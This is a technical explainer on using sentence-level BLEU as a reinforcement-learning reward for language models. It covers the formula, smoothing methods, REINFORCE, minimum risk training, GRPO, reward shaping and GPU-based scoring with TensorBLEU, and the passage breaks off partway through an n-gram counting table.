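# BLEU as a per-sentence reward for training language models, and the risks of optimising a proxy metric

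## What is BLEU, and how does it score a single sentence?

BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, is an automatic score for machine-written text, based on how many short word sequences the text shares with one or more trusted versions of the same text. Scores range from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues published BLEU in 2002 because asking people to judge translations was slow and expensive, and it became the standard measure of machine translation. Since 2015, researchers have also used it to train models. The model writes a sentence, BLEU scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring sentences more likely. This requires a separate score for every sentence, but Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set at once, and the mismatch causes most of the complications below.

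A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. It writes by choosing a piece, appending it and repeating the process. These pieces are called tokens, and many are smaller than a word. The system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), by Wu, Schuster and colleagues, splits "feud" into "fe" and "ud", and uses a vocabulary of only 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. A reference is a text that someone has accepted as a good answer, usually a human translation, though a stronger model can also supply it.

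Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model so that each token of the reference becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning instead trains on the model's own outputs. A program assigns each output a number, the reward, and training raises the probability of outputs with a high reward. Nobody can compute translation quality directly, so the reward is normally a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality people care about. BLEU takes little compute, since it needs only a reference and some counting.

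### The formula

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and BLEU normally counts runs of one to four words. For each length n, it computes a precision, pₙ, which is the fraction of n-grams in the candidate (the text being evaluated) that also occur in the reference.

A bad candidate can easily get a high score on plain precision. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the candidate is the word "the" repeated seven times. Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the counts, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

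Clipping does not penalise candidates that are too short. "The cat sat on" has a precision of 1 at every n-gram length, even though it omits a third of the reference. BLEU therefore uses a brevity penalty, BP, to lower the scores of short candidates. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, then BP is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. For the four-word candidate that is exp(1 − 6/4), or about 0.61. For a 12-word candidate, BP is about 0.92 if the reference has 13 words and 0.26 if it has 28. BLEU has no separate penalty for long candidates, because every surplus word that fails to match already lowers the precisions.

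The score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, a guide for users of its translation service, gives the usual interpretation that single-word matches reflect whether the content is there and longer matches reflect whether the text is fluent. Those are tendencies at best. Dropping "a" lowers the score as much as naming the wrong space agency, and dropping "not" lowers it no more than dropping any other word, even though it reverses the meaning.

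### One sentence at a time

To score a test set, the program adds up the matches over all sentences, adds up the n-grams over all candidates, and then divides, rather than averaging the BLEU scores of individual sentences. The documentation of NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing, has a two-sentence example in which the pooled score is 0.5920 and the average of the two separate scores is 0.6223. Pooling gives long sentences more weight. It also hides sentences that share no 4-gram with their reference, because in a test set of reasonable size some other sentence will share one, so p₄ is practically never zero.

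For one sentence it often is. Take the same reference, "the cat sat on the mat", and the candidate "the cat is on the mat". Both have six words, so the brevity penalty is 1.

- Single words: "is" has no match and the other five do, so p₁ = 5/6.
- Pairs: "the cat", "on the" and "the mat" match, so p₂ = 3/5.
- Triples: only "on the mat" matches, so p₃ = 1/4.
- Runs of four: all three contain "is", so p₄ = 0/3.

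The geometric mean multiplies these numbers together, so a single zero makes the product zero. A candidate with one wrong word out of six can therefore get the same score as a string of gibberish. Longer sentences can also score zero. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the reference describes NASA's Opportunity rover battling a massive dust storm on Mars, and the candidate is "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars." Most readers would accept that translation, but it has no 4-gram in common with the reference, so its BLEU is 0.

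Zero scores are a nuisance in evaluation and a worse problem in training. As Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) pointed out in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, when every candidate scores zero, an optimiser cannot distinguish one with no matches from one with many matching words, pairs and triples, so it has no direction in which to improve.

### Smoothing

The standard fix is to smooth the counts, adjusting them so that a missing 4-gram lowers the score without reducing it to zero. Chen and Cherry (2014) collected seven smoothing methods, three of them their own, in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*.

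The simplest smoothing method replaces a zero count with a small constant, such as 0.1. Another, from *ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004), adds one to both the matches and the total for every n above 1. Single-word counts stay unchanged, so a candidate that shares no words with the reference still scores zero. A third comes from the scoring script of NIST, the American standards institute. It gives the first n-gram length without a match a count of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on.

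Chen and Cherry worried that the halving rule scores short candidates too highly, because a fixed count of 1/2 is a large fraction of a small total. They proposed a count that grows with the logarithm of the candidate's length. With their settings, it is below 1/2 for candidates of up to about 12 words. They also proposed averaging each match count with those of the neighbouring n-gram lengths, and combining this averaging with the length-scaled count. The remaining method, from Gao and He, pulls p₃ and p₄ towards the values expected from how precision fell at the shorter n-gram lengths.

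The choice of method changes the reward a good deal. The table applies six of the methods to the cat on the mat and to a second candidate, "a cat sat on the rug by the door". The second candidate gets more of the sentence wrong, but it contains the 4-gram "cat sat on the".

| Smoothing | "the cat is on the mat" | "a cat sat on the rug by the door" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.32 |
| Zero count becomes 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
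| Zero count scaled by length | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Zero count becomes 1/2, then 1/4 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Average with neighbouring counts | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Pull towards the expected precision | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Add one for n of 2 and above | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The output with the rug by the door scores higher with no smoothing or with a constant of 0.1, while the one with the cat on the mat scores higher in every other row. Training that favours the higher-scoring output would therefore push the model in opposite directions depending on the smoothing setting, which many papers would report only in an appendix, if at all.

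It is also easy to choose a smoothing setting by accident, because tools have different defaults. NLTK applies no smoothing unless the user asks for it, so its default score for the cat on the mat is 0. sacreBLEU, another common scoring tool, uses the halving rule by default (in *bleu.py*) and gives the same sentence 0.38. Very short outputs can also score 0 by default. "The cat sat" has no 4-grams, so p₄ is 0/0 and the score is 0. sacreBLEU's "effective order" option averages only over the n-gram lengths that the candidate is long enough to contain. With this option, the sentence gets 0.37, and the brevity penalty accounts for all of the loss. sacreBLEU prints a warning that recommends the option for single sentences, but leaves it off by default.

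Some smoothing methods adjust only zero match counts, while others change the score even when there are none. NLTK's documentation shows the results of all of them on an 18-word sentence that has matches at every n-gram length and so needs no smoothing. The constant, the halving rule and the length-scaled count leave its score at 0.41, while add-one raises it to 0.45 and averaging with the neighbours to 0.49.

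The way BLEU is smoothed can affect a system trained on the score. The evidence comes from an older generation of translation software, which combined several component scores and used an optimiser to weight them. Nakov and colleagues studied an optimiser that learned from pairs of candidate translations, ranked by BLEU with one added to the counts at every n-gram length. Its translations came out too short, partly because the smoothing raised the precisions but left the brevity penalty unchanged. They argued that an extra match implies an extra word in the reference, but the penalty still used the old, shorter reference length. As a result, short translations scored relatively better than they do under ordinary BLEU.

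One of their remedies was to add one to the reference length too, which would lower the score of "the cat sat on" from 0.61 to 0.47. Their fixes for the length problem raised test-set BLEU by up to 0.65 points (on the scale of 100) on one Arabic–English dataset and 0.37 on another. Besides smoothing, scoring each sentence in isolation encouraged short output, and the problem went away when they optimised a pooled, corpus-level score.

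Chen and Cherry found much less to worry about. They tuned a system of the same general kind with each of their seven methods and with none, and on the smaller set of component scores no two results differed significantly. On one Chinese–English test set the averages ran from 35.5 to 35.8. With nearly 7,000 features, their best method beat no smoothing on three test sets out of four, but on the fourth no smoothing beat every smoothed version they tried, and they declined to draw a conclusion. (All seven methods did agree better with human rankings of single sentences than unsmoothed BLEU.)

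It is unclear how widely that reassurance applies. Their optimiser chose among the 100 best candidates of a competent system, and unsmoothed BLEU did about as well, which suggests that zero counts were not a serious obstacle there. Zero counts will be far more common for a model that writes short answers or is still poor at its task. Neither experiment involved a neural network learning from its own samples.

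### More than one reference

A sentence usually has many good translations, and BLEU can take several references. The program then clips each n-gram's count at the highest count in any single reference. It sets r to the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate, or the shorter one if two are equally close.

Suppose a second translator had written "a cat is on the mat". The same candidate, "the cat is on the mat", now matches on all six words, all five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three 4-grams, so its unsmoothed BLEU rises from 0 to 0.84. Matches can come from different references. Here, "the cat" comes from the first translator and "cat is" from the second.

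The effect is smaller on longer texts but still large by the standards of the field. NLTK's 18-word example sentence scores 0.41 against one reference and 0.50 against three. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) describes an English–Finnish system that scored 22.04 on a test set with one reference and 25.25 with two. Most datasets have only one reference per sentence, so a per-sentence reward depends heavily on which of several acceptable wordings the translator happened to pick, and a model that produces a different one gets little credit for it.

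### GLEU and ROUGE

Wu and colleagues, who built Google's translation system, wanted a per-sentence reward and defined their own score, GLEU, instead of using BLEU. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words and counts the matches between the output and the reference. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the output, and recall is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. GLEU is the smaller of the two.

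In the running example, the candidate and the reference each have 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 n-grams, of which 5 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 9 match. Precision and recall are both 9/18, so GLEU is 0.5. None of the candidate's three 4-grams match, which would make BLEU zero without smoothing. In GLEU they are only three misses out of 18, so it needs no smoothing constant.

GLEU doesn't need a brevity penalty either. "The cat sat on" has perfect precision, but it covers only 10 of the reference's 18 n-grams, so it scores 0.56. The sentence about the rug by the door has the opposite problem. Only 11 of its 30 n-grams match the reference, so it scores 0.37.

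Wu and colleagues chose GLEU because BLEU was designed for a corpus and has "undesirable properties" on single sentences. In their experiments, GLEU followed BLEU quite well at corpus level without those drawbacks. They did not list the drawbacks, though the zero count is the obvious candidate.

Research on summaries relies on ROUGE, a family of recall-oriented scores related to BLEU. Basic ROUGE divides the number of matching n-grams by the total number in the reference, so it measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. That suits summaries, where leaving out an important point is a typical failure.

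A popular variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and combines the recall and precision of that series. In the example of the cat on the mat, the series is "the cat on the mat", five words out of six, so ROUGE-L is 0.83. Lin and Och give the example of the reference "police killed the gunman", for which "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, although it reverses who killed whom.

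### What counts as a word

These counts depend on how the text is split into words. The software that splits it, called a tokeniser, determines whether "rich-text" is one unit or two, whether a full stop belongs to the word before it, and whether "The" matches "the". The same translation can therefore get different BLEU scores with different tokenisers.

Post scored the output of one translation system in twelve language directions from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation, an annual competition, using several common kinds of preprocessing. The choice of preprocessing changed the scores by about one point on average. For German to English, the score was 31.2 with a popular tokeniser and 33.0 with the conference's official script, which rose to 34.2 when capital letters were ignored.

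Mistakes could distort scores more. Many older systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and if a researcher accidentally did the same to the reference, the placeholders would count as matches. When Post simulated this error, the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. Differences of this size often exceed the improvements that papers report for new methods. Post checked a handful of influential papers and could not always tell which settings they had used.

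Matt Post wrote sacreBLEU to standardise how BLEU is computed. It takes ordinary text and splits it into tokens by its own fixed rules. For the standard test sets, it also downloads the references itself, so that users can't preprocess them. It then prints a short string for users to include in their papers, which records the tokeniser, the smoothing, the number of references and the program version. Two scores with the same string on the same test set are comparable.

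A training reward does not have to meet that standard, because it only compares one model's outputs with each other, and any consistent way of splitting the text works. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) therefore counts n-grams of the model's own token IDs without turning them back into words (Token-ID BLEU), and keeps sacreBLEU for published results. The reward and the published score can then differ on the same sentence, because a word that the model's vocabulary splits into three tokens counts as three unigrams in the reward and one in the published score.

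## How does a BLEU score train a language model?

BLEU became a training reward largely because researchers already used it to score translation models on test sets. They trained those models to predict the next word of a reference translation, and a model can get better at that without its BLEU score rising. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) proposed training models directly on the metric used to evaluate them.

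BLEU was also convenient because it needs no human in the loop and no reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score outputs. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) returned to BLEU in *BLEUBERI* partly because training a reward model requires a large collection of human judgements and a strong language model to build on.

BLEU is not differentiable, so ordinary training can't optimise it directly. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by using the gradient, which is the rate at which the objective changes as each parameter changes. But BLEU counts matches between whole words. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the probabilities slightly and usually leaves the most probable words the same, so the score doesn't change. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the gradient of the probability that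 the model assigned to its output, not the gradient of the score.

### Exposure bias

Supervised fine-tuning has another weakness, which Ranzato and colleagues called exposure bias. The model learns to continue the reference text, but in use it has to continue its own. One odd word puts it in a position training never covered, so the next word is more likely to be odd too, and the errors build up along the sentence.

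An earlier remedy sometimes fed the model its own previous word during training, but kept the reference word at each position as the target. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The target for the fifth word is still "walk", so training pushes the model towards writing "walk" twice. A reward for the whole sentence avoids this problem because it scores whatever the model wrote, with no fixed target at any position.

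### REINFORCE

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes output y for a given prompt, and R(y) the BLEU of that output. The aim is to raise the expected reward J, which is the average BLEU of all possible outputs, weighted by their probability:

J = Σ p(y) R(y)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences, so nobody can compute this sum. Its gradient is more manageable. The BLEU of a given sentence doesn't depend on the model's parameters, and only its probability does, so

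∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y). Substituting p(y) ∇log p(y) for ∇p(y) gives

∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

The gradient of the expected BLEU score is an average over the model's own outputs, so it can be estimated from samples. The training program draws an output y from the model, computes its BLEU score R(y), and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction R(y) ∇log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to y. A single step may lower the expected score, but on average the steps point in the direction that raises it. Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992. It is the simplest of the policy gradient methods, which sample outputs and make the better ones more probable.

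REINFORCE updates a model in much the same way as supervised training. Supervised training moves the parameters along ∇log p(reference). REINFORCE uses the same gradient for a sentence generated by the model instead of the reference, and scales the step by that sentence's BLEU score.

### Baselines

BLEU is never negative, so this version of REINFORCE raises the probability of every output it samples, including the bad ones. Good outputs become more likely relative to bad ones only because their updates are larger, which makes training very noisy.

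In the smoothing table in the previous section, "the cat is on the mat" has a BLEU of 0.38 and "a cat sat on the rug by the door" has 0.32. Suppose the model writes each output half the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first. Sampling the first output then gives a step of 0.38 × 0.5 = +0.19, and sampling the second gives 0.32 × (−0.5) = −0.16. The average step is +0.015, which is correct, but each step is more than ten times that size and half of them go the wrong way.

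Subtracting a baseline b from the reward can reduce this noise. The step becomes (R(y) − b) ∇log p(y), so a sampled output becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds b. With b = 0.35, both outputs in the example give a step of exactly +0.015, so the noise disappears, though some would remain with more than two possible outputs. The average step stays the same for any b that doesn't depend on the sampled output. The baseline subtracts b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = b Σ ∇p(y) from the average, and this is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

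Ranzato and colleagues set the baseline with a linear regression that predicts the reward at each position from the network's internal state. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate the future reward from choosing each possible next word. The critic takes the reference as an input, which is legitimate because the critic is used only during training. On a small German–English dataset, replacing the linear-regression baseline with the critic's estimates raised REINFORCE's test BLEU from 20.9 to 22.2.

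Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found no such benefit. They used much larger models, and adding a learned baseline changed BLEU by +0.02, −0.04 and +0.01 in three translation directions. They suggest that their models concentrated so much probability on a few outputs that a single sample was already representative. But their baseline network had no access to the reference, so the two results don't conflict directly.

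### Starting from a supervised model

REINFORCE learns only from text the model samples. An untrained model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary of about 10,000 words, so its samples are gibberish, and their near-zero BLEU scores barely distinguish better samples from worse ones. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time.

Their solution, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts from a supervised model and hands the sentence over to REINFORCE a few words at a time, from the end backwards. Their translation system used this schedule:

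1. Train on the references in the ordinary supervised way for 25 passes through the data.
2. For five more passes, keep supervised training for all but the last three words of each sentence. The model writes those three words itself, and REINFORCE trains them.
3. Hand over another three words, train for five passes, and repeat until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence.

At first the model finished a sentence that was nearly all reference text, and by the last stage it wrote the whole sentence, as it will in use. Sentences were cut off at 25 words, so this handover took eight or nine stages.

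Starting from a supervised model seems to have mattered more than switching gradually to REINFORCE. Bahdanau and colleagues ran REINFORCE from a supervised model without a gradual schedule and matched MIXER's published score, though their supervised model was 1.6 BLEU points stronger than MIXER's. Later work generally dropped the schedule.

Many researchers kept some supervised training throughout. Bahdanau and colleagues found that the model could become almost deterministic early on. Once one word has nearly all the probability at each position, every sample is the same and the gradient vanishes. Adding a supervised term with a weight of 0.1 helped. Wu, Tian and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 0.3 on the supervised objective and 0.7 on BLEU. This scored 0.16 to 0.32 points higher than REINFORCE alone, and that gain was between a third and a half of the total improvement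 over their supervised models.

They also compared two ways of producing the outputs to score. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step, so it finds good translations that closely resemble each other. Random sampling from the model's probabilities gives more varied translations, but they are worse on average. Models trained on random samples scored 0.16 to 0.28 BLEU points higher than those trained on beam search outputs.

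### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, arrived at nearly the same objective from an older tradition in translation research. In that tradition, "risk" means expected loss, so if the loss is minus BLEU, minimising the risk maximises the expected reward.

They illustrate it with three candidate translations that have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Raising the best candidate's probability to 0.7 and lowering the other two to 0.1 and 0.2 reduces the risk to −0.83.

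Real models have far too many candidates to list, so Shen and colleagues draw 100 samples for each sentence, remove duplicates and add the reference. They then treat this small set as if it contained every possible output, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

The sum in the denominator runs over the set. The exponent α controls how much the original probabilities affect the weights, and results were very sensitive to it. Shen and colleagues settled on 0.005, which makes the weights almost equal. A candidate that is a million times more probable than another gets only 7% more weight.

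Training then raises the Q-weighted average BLEU of the set. The gradient is α Σ Q(y) (R(y) − R̄) ∇log p(y), where R̄ is that weighted average, so the method has a built-in baseline. It also compares many outputs for the same sentence, whereas MIXER used only one. Some later versions need less computation. *Beyond BLEU* (2019), for example, uses eight candidates from a list of the model's best translations and leaves the reference out of the set.

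Rescaling has a theoretical cost, however. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that this common form of minimum risk training does not maximise the expected reward. Their counterexample is a model with one parameter, θ, between 0 and 0.5, and three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
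| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

Raising θ makes both the best and the worst outputs more probable. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25. Minimum risk training with α = 1 and two samples at a time instead converges to a θ of about 0.295.

The method raises θ too far because it leaves out outputs that are missing from the sample. If the two samples are a and c, the method rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Raising θ then seems to move probability only from c to a, although some also goes to b. Samples that include b push θ back down, but not enough to compensate.

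The error in this example barely lowers the expected reward, which is 0.5605 at the wrong value and 0.5625 at the right one. The counterexample shows that minimum risk training lacks a guarantee that REINFORCE has, but it doesn't show that minimum risk training produces worse models. In Choshen and colleagues' simulations, with 20 samples and α at 0.005, the two methods behaved much alike. The researchers also thought the rescaling might speed up learning, because outputs outside the sample don't lose probability.

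### GRPO

The simplest way to get a baseline is to sample several outputs for the same prompt and average their scores. Google did this in 2016 for its translation system, and it is also the basis of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that saves memory by omitting PPO's critic. Chang and colleagues used GRPO for their BLEU-trained models.

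For a group of outputs with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, GRPO computes an advantage for each one:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in output i gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a fixed reference model.

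Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, which amplifies small differences in BLEU. If four outputs score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four outputs that score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get the same advantages, even though a few chance word matches with the reference can produce differences that small in a long answer.

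The problem is milder when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, and a group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no update. Even so, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a group split seven to one gets inflated advantages. The BLEU scores in a group are rarely all identical, so almost every group produces a full-sized update, however little its outputs differ.

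This also makes the choice of smoothing more important. For a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so a smoothing change that reverses the order of the scores also reverses the update.

There are two easy fixes. The first, used in *OR Else* (2026), is to set a minimum for the standard deviation. A minimum of 0.05 would shrink the advantages in the group of near-identical scores to at most 0.03. The second is to drop the division and use only the reward minus the group mean. Liu and colleagues did this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), in a version called Dr. GRPO. They argued that dividing gives some prompts more weight than others for no good reason. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Murphy shows that Dr. GRPO is the same, up to a constant factor, as comparing each output with the average of the others.

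GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, so it penalises each token of a long bad output less than each token of a short one. Liu and colleagues removed this division too.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) defends the division, arguing that emphasising the differences between outputs for the same prompt keeps the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse. That is a good reason to amplify small differences if they reflect quality, but with BLEU and a single reference, many of them probably reflect the translator's choice of words.

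### What "dense" means

Filipek calls BLEU a dense reward. "Dense" has at least three meanings in this literature, and per-sentence BLEU fits only two of them.

Filipek means that each output gets its own score, instead of one pooled score for the whole batch. Policy gradients need separate scores because if 64 outputs all receive the same reward, subtracting their average leaves zero for each, and nothing distinguishes the good outputs from the bad during training.

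"Dense" can also mean graded rather than right or wrong. Smoothed BLEU gives "the cat is on the mat" partial credit, while a reward for exact matches gives it 0. But Choshen and colleagues point out that almost every possible sentence is a wrong translation and earns nothing. The grades are therefore useful only near the reference, and even there they depend on smoothing.

In reinforcement learning, a dense reward arrives after every action, and for a language model each token is an action. BLEU is normally sparse because it arrives once, at the end of the sentence. REINFORCE multiplies the logarithm of the sentence's probability by R(y). That logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for the tokens, so this is equivalent to giving every token the same reward, as Choshen and colleagues note. In "the cat is on the mat", the mistaken "is" gets the same reward as "mat". The model can still learn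 to prefer "sat", but only over many samples, because sentences with "sat" in that position score higher on average.

### Reward shaping

Bahdanau and colleagues turned the single score into a reward for every token. They computed BLEU for each prefix of the output, meaning the first word, the first two words and so on, and rewarded each token with the change in score that it caused:

rₜ = R(first t tokens) − R(first t − 1 tokens)

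These rewards add up to the BLEU of the complete sentence. The technique is called reward shaping, and a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell guarantees that shaping of this kind doesn't change which policy is best.

The table shows the result for "the cat is on the mat", scored against the reference "the cat sat on the mat" with add-one smoothing for n-grams of two or more words.

| Token | BLEU so far | Reward for this token | Total reward from here on |
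|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| cat | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| is | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| on | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| the | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| mat | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The only wrong word earns more than the "on" and "the" that follow it. Each extra word relaxes the brevity penalty, and at this point that outweighs the loss of precision. "Sat" would have earned 0.23, so the reward does favour the right word, but nobody could find the mistake by looking for the lowest number in the column. (Learned metrics, neural networks trained to predict human ratings, offer another source of token-level rewards.)

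With shaped rewards, REINFORCE weights each token by the sum of rewards from that token onward, because a token can't affect earlier rewards. This sum, shown in the last column, equals the final BLEU minus the BLEU of the prefix before the token. The prefix score depends only on earlier tokens, so it acts as a baseline. Shaping can therefore make REINFORCE's updates less noisy without changing their average.

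It is no great surprise, then, that Wu, Tian and colleagues found almost no effect. They ran each setting at least five times and compared shaped rewards with a single reward at the end:

| Translation direction | Supervised only | Reward at the end | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 27.02 | 27.22 | 27.23 |
| English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.46 | 34.47 |
| Chinese–English | 24.29 | 24.70 | 24.72 |

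Bahdanau and colleagues saw a moderate benefit from shaping. Without it, their best validation BLEU fell from 23.16 to 22.61. But unlike Wu, Tian and colleagues, they were training a critic, which had to learn the value of each word from the rewards. They had introduced shaping because a single score at the end gave the critic very little to learn from.

The reward itself may have contributed little, which would also explain why neither shaping nor a learned baseline mattered in the larger models. Choshen and colleagues got nearly the same improvement in BLEU when they gave every output a reward of 1.

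## What made BLEU rewards slow to compute, and what has changed?

BLEU takes only counting and a little arithmetic, but the standard programs run on a CPU and score outputs one at a time. The model runs on GPUs, chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, and these may sit idle until the scores are ready. In October 2025 Filipek published TensorBLEU, a program that does the counting on the GPU, and reported speed-ups of up to 40 times. How much this speeds up training depends on how long the rest of a training step takes.

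### Where the time goes

In each training step, the model samples a batch of outputs, a program scores them, and the training software updates the model's parameters. Many systems use separate software for sampling, so they also have to copy the new parameters to it before the next step.

Sampling is slow because a language model writes one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an output of 1,024 tokens takes about 1,024 sequential passes through the model (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Scoring and updating work on finished outputs, so they can process all the tokens of an output together. Even a reward model needs only one pass per output, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls the time this takes negligible.

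Outputs also differ in length, and an ordinary training loop waits for the longest. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives timings for one step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Half the outputs finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds.

Sampling time grows roughly in proportion to the number of outputs once the batch is large enough, according to *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026). In 2016, Google's translation team drew 15 samples for every sentence. Its reinforcement learning for English–French took about three days for 400,000 steps, after about six days of supervised training on 96 GPUs.

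In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, sampling takes half of training time or more. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *EfficientRollout* reports 64% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and *SPEC-RL* (2025) reports that the share is often above 60%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports 49% with a 32-billion-parameter model, and 58% with longer outputs. It also cites earlier figures from about 70% to over 90%.

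These figures all come from work on making sampling faster, so the researchers had some reason to pick workloads where sampling dominates. Papers about other parts of training report that sampling took a smaller share of the time, 45% in *T2SPO* (2026) and 31% in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), where the standard method also had to update a critic.

Output length seems to matter most. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning for models that reason in Cantonese. In the first, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, sampling took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. In the second, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, it took 81% and 87%. Other settings also changed between the stages, but the researchers attribute the increase to the longer reasoning.

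### From the GPU to a Python loop

The sampled outputs start as a grid of token numbers in GPU memory, with one row per output. Scoring them with NLTK takes four steps:

1. Copy the grid from the GPU to the CPU's memory.
2. Turn each row into a Python list.
3. Go through the outputs one by one, counting the n-grams in each output and its reference, clipping the counts and computing the score.
4. Send the scores back to the GPU for the update.

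sacreBLEU takes text, so the program also has to turn the token numbers back into words.

Most of the delay probably comes from the loop over outputs rather than from moving the data. A batch of 256 outputs with 1,024 tokens each takes up about 2 megabytes at 8 bytes per token, and a modern connection can move that in under a millisecond. In Filipek's timings, NLTK took 764 milliseconds to score a batch of this size, or about 3 milliseconds per output, and doubling the number of outputs doubled the time.

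A BLEU function can accept a GPU setting and still count n-grams on the CPU. The function in PyTorch's *Source code for torcheval.metrics.functional.text.bleu* has a device setting, but it takes text strings as input and counts n-grams with Python's ordinary counting tool.

Filipek ran into the problem while training Reactive Transformers, models with a memory that carries information from one exchange to the next. The reward combined BLEU with cosine similarity, which compares two texts through lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Each answer needed several BLEU scores because the program compared it with a reference and with earlier exchanges, to check that the model had remembered them. The program also kept moving data between the GPU, where it computed cosine similarity, and the CPU, where it computed BLEU. If generating the answers, updating the memory and scoring take 6 seconds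 in all, half a second for the reward is 8% of the time, which Filipek considers noticeable.

### How TensorBLEU counts n-grams

TensorBLEU counts n-grams in parallel using a table with a row for each output and a column for each n-gram that occurs in the batch. A table with a column for every possible n-gram would not fit in memory, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁸ 4-grams.

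Consider a batch of two outputs, "the cat is on the mat" and "the cat sat on the cat", which share the reference "the cat sat on the mat". Suppose that every word is one token. TensorBLEU counts the pairs as follows:

1. PyTorch's `unfold` function slides a window two tokens wide along every row at once and returns all the pairs. It doesn't copy the data.
2. The `torch.unique` function collects the pairs from the outputs and references, finds seven different ones and numbers them from 0 to 6. This is the dictionary for the batch.
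3. The program adds 7 to every number in the second output. The first output now uses the numbers 0 to 6 and the second uses 7 to 13, so their counts can't mix.
4. A single call to `torch.bincount` counts how often each of the 14 numbers occurs. The program then splits the result into two rows of seven counts.
5. The program counts the reference pairs in the same way and clips the output counts.

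The table shows the counts before clipping.

| Pair | Number | "the cat is on the mat" | "the cat sat on the cat" | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| the mat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat sat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cat is | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sat on | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
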